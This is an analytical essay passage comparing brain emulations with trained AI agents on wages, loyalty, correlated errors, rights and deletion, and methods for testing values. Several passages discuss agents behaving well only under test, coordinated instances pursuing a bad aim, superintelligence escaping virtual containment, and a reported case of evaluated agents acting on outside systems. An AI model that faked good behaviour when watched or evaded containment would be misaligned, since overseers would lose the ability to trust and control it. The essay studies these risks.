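Wages would fall because emulated workers could be copied. An emulated engineer might think that a copy of her could have a life worth living on $30,000 a year. As long as the wage is higher than that, she has a reason to allow another copy, which could borrow the money for its own hardware. A few such engineers would be enough to push down the wage for everyone. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected almost all wages to end up within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, or roughly $80,000 in this example. He expected these workers to be free of hunger and sickness and to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, though they might work 12 hours a day.

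A firm using a trained agent would pay the agent's developer instead of a wage. The developer might charge almost as much as a human engineer costs if no other company had such an agent, or not much more than $21,000 if several did. The firm could pay a similar amount for emulations, but they would keep part of the money or use it to repay their loans, while the agent's developer would keep whatever remained after its costs.

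Human engineers would lose income either way. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers may multiply faster than the equipment they need, which would make each worker less valuable. New technology might keep wages up for a while, but probably not forever, because land and energy are limited. In 1994 Hanson was more hopeful, since total wealth would grow and people who owned shares or property could become richer without working, but this would be little help to engineers who owned neither.

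The firm could also pay to run its emulated engineers faster. Hanson expected the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so 100 engineers working at ten times human speed would need about the same hardware budget as 1,000 at normal speed. He thought emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, one engineer could in theory do the whole department's work, but would experience a one-day test of a physical part as a wait of almost three years. A trained agent working at that speed would face the same delay.

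#### Loyalty

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described how an employer could keep emulations loyal. The employer would test an emulation thoroughly, including in staged situations, and save its state. Each day's workers would be fresh copies of that saved state, and the employer would delete them before experience could change their values. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves in this way for shared aims.

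The engineer might accept this. Hanson thought emulations would come to see the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much. But the copies might be more loyal to each other than to the firm. He expected copies of one person to trust each other more than family members do, and to negotiate over work as a group. The firm would face a thousand workers with nearly the same opinions, so an offer that insulted one would probably insult them all.

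As far as anyone knows, a trained agent has no earlier career or family to compete with the firm for its loyalty. That loyalty depends on what training rewarded, and the agent may have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. The developer could also change every instance overnight. Hanson's response to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, separates his claims about emulations from a more general argument that shared values make coordination easier. The general argument applies to trained agents too. If training gave them a bad aim, a thousand instances could work together toward it.

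#### Errors that every copy makes

Suppose each engineer misses 10 percent of the flaws in a design. If three engineers check it independently, all three will miss only 0.1 percent. Now suppose the three are copies of one engineer, and half of the flaws each misses are of a kind the original never learned to notice. All three will then miss just over 5 percent, about 50 times as many, and adding another hundred copies would hardly help.

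This problem is equally serious for emulations and trained agents. Hanson conceded that copies would be at a disadvantage in creative work, but he thought many identical workers might do well in trades such as contract law, where a reputation for consistency is valuable. He later pictured work teams that combine different styles of thinking. The firm could do the same by hiring 100 copies each of ten engineers, though this would mean training ten people instead of one. It could also mix agents from several developers, but agents that had learned from much the same human text might still share some errors.

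#### A year later

Shulman suggested improving emulations by experiment. A firm would teach many copies in different ways, duplicate the best one and delete the rest. If the copies' productivity varied with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best of 1,000 would typically be about 16 percent more productive than the average. Four rounds in a year would raise productivity by about 80 percent, provided the differences were real and each round gained as much as the first.

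They would probably run out, because the firm would be improving an education without redesigning the brain. Hanson expected only a limited set of useful changes to emulated minds. He also thought minds would become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. At 1,000 times human speed, an engineer would live through 300 years in about 110 days, after which the firm would have to return to a younger saved copy.

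The firm would keep emulations loyal by starting them from the same saved state each day, but this would also limit their progress because they could not learn from the day before. Hanson estimated that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks.

Trained agents could improve more. Their developer could pool the year's experience of all 1,000 instances and change the network's design. If the time horizons METR measures on software tasks kept growing at their recent pace for a year, new models could handle tasks about ten times as long. But each new model might have new faults or different values, so the firm would have to test its whole workforce again.

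### Rights, crimes and deletion

An emulated engineer would remember having had legal rights until the day of the scan, and could ask for them back. Restoring them would be difficult under existing law, because a rule of one person, one vote would give more votes to anyone who made more copies of themselves, and a court would have to decide which copies to punish for a crime. In 1994 Hanson suggested holding all copies responsible for what any one of them did, using fines where possible and letting them buy insurance. Lenders could refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

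He thought it especially unwise to treat emulations as property. He wrote that short people do not rise up and kill the tall, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Groups that are enslaved or live apart from the rest of society are more likely to rebel. He therefore wanted emulations to live, work and trade under the same institutions as everyone else.

Deleting a copy raises a harder moral question. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Even someone who expects to survive the machine might object to being deleted at the end of a shift, because none of the remaining engineers would remember the deleted copy's day, whereas the person rebuilt elsewhere remembers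 everything.

Researchers would face such questions before they emulated any human. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. An emulated mouse can at least be compared with a real mouse, but an agent trained from scratch has no original to use as a guide. Chalmers wrote that if the inhabitants of a virtual world were conscious, switching that world off would be a form of genocide, though its builders could slow it down.

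*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that preventing AI from threatening people is in tension with avoiding the mistreatment of AI that deserves moral consideration. The firm's loyalty system is a clear case, since constantly testing and resetting its engineers would make them safer to employ but would be a terrible thing to do to a person. The problem is more obvious with emulations, because their resemblance to people is hard to overlook.

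### Which order to prefer

Chalmers summed up his advice in seven maxims:

1. Build human-based AI first, if possible.
2. If not, give AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slow.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow no "red pills", his term, from the film *The Matrix*, for anything inside a virtual world that lets its inhabitants out.
7. Minimize input from our world.

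Chalmers himself thought that no virtual world could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had acted on outside systems in July.

Hanson argued that whether AI obeys the law matters more than what it values. Chalmers replied that people might have little to offer much more powerful systems in return for keeping a contract, and that invading societies have often ignored the laws of the people they invaded. This objection applies more strongly to trained agents than to early emulations, which would start with human motives and ties to human society.

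Salamon saw emulation as a possible way to gain time. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to design safer AI. But they would have only four years of computer time, so the gain would be much smaller for safety research that depends on large training runs. Salamon was also unsure that anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI too.

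Some critics go further and consider emulation research harmful on balance. They accept that a finished human emulation could be very useful but, like Bostrom, expect partial results to speed up other AI first. On this view, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem does harm, and most projects would stop in that range. The critics also warn against using machine learning to fill in what researchers cannot measure, because each part trained this way makes the emulation less of a copy and so weakens the reason to expect it to have human values.

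Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more favorable view from the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg. They concluded that emulation research may not help other AI much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. If so, mapping a brain's wiring is less risky than working out how it learns. Ordinary AI is already so far ahead that the critics' fear matters less, but emulations are also less likely to come first.

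Security would matter whichever side is right, since a thief could copy an emulation as easily as any other file. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favored publishing emulation technology. They argued that doing so would make the technology safer if people could secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they could not.

### Testing values in simulated societies

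If trained agents come first, Chalmers's second maxim requires some way to check their values. The engineer Jacob Cannell proposes one in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*:

1. Build a virtual world with primitive technology, and perhaps magic, whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer or a simulation.
2. Let a society of agents grow up there, cooperating and competing to survive.
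3. Create situations in which an agent's choices affect others. Human judges score how far it acts for the others' benefit, and a simpler AI learns to predict their scores so that it can grade many more cases.
4. Offer the most successful agent a final choice. It can revive and empower all the others at the cost of its own life, or keep permanent power at their expense.
5. Develop the designs that do well, and test larger versions of them.

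The agents never learn that anyone is judging them, so they have no reason to fake good behavior. Cannell worries about religion because an agent that expected a reward in an afterlife might behave well without caring about anyone. He expects agents to start with a drive to increase their own power and to become altruistic as they mature, so the judges would have to test them repeatedly.

Cannell is optimistic partly because he thinks that deep learning is converging on the brain's design and that AI raised in a human-like culture will turn out human-like. The evidence for convergence is less encouraging in vision, where Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate recent networks had become worse models of the visual cortex.

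The larger problem is that the test requires agents that know little, which makes them less useful to employers. A model pretrained on human text has learned what a simulation is and could infer that it may be in one. Cannell's method therefore suits agents trained from scratch, as on the strong reading. Even then, developers would have to teach a successful design about our world before it could do most human jobs, and an agent that was kind to simulated villagers may not stay kind after that training.
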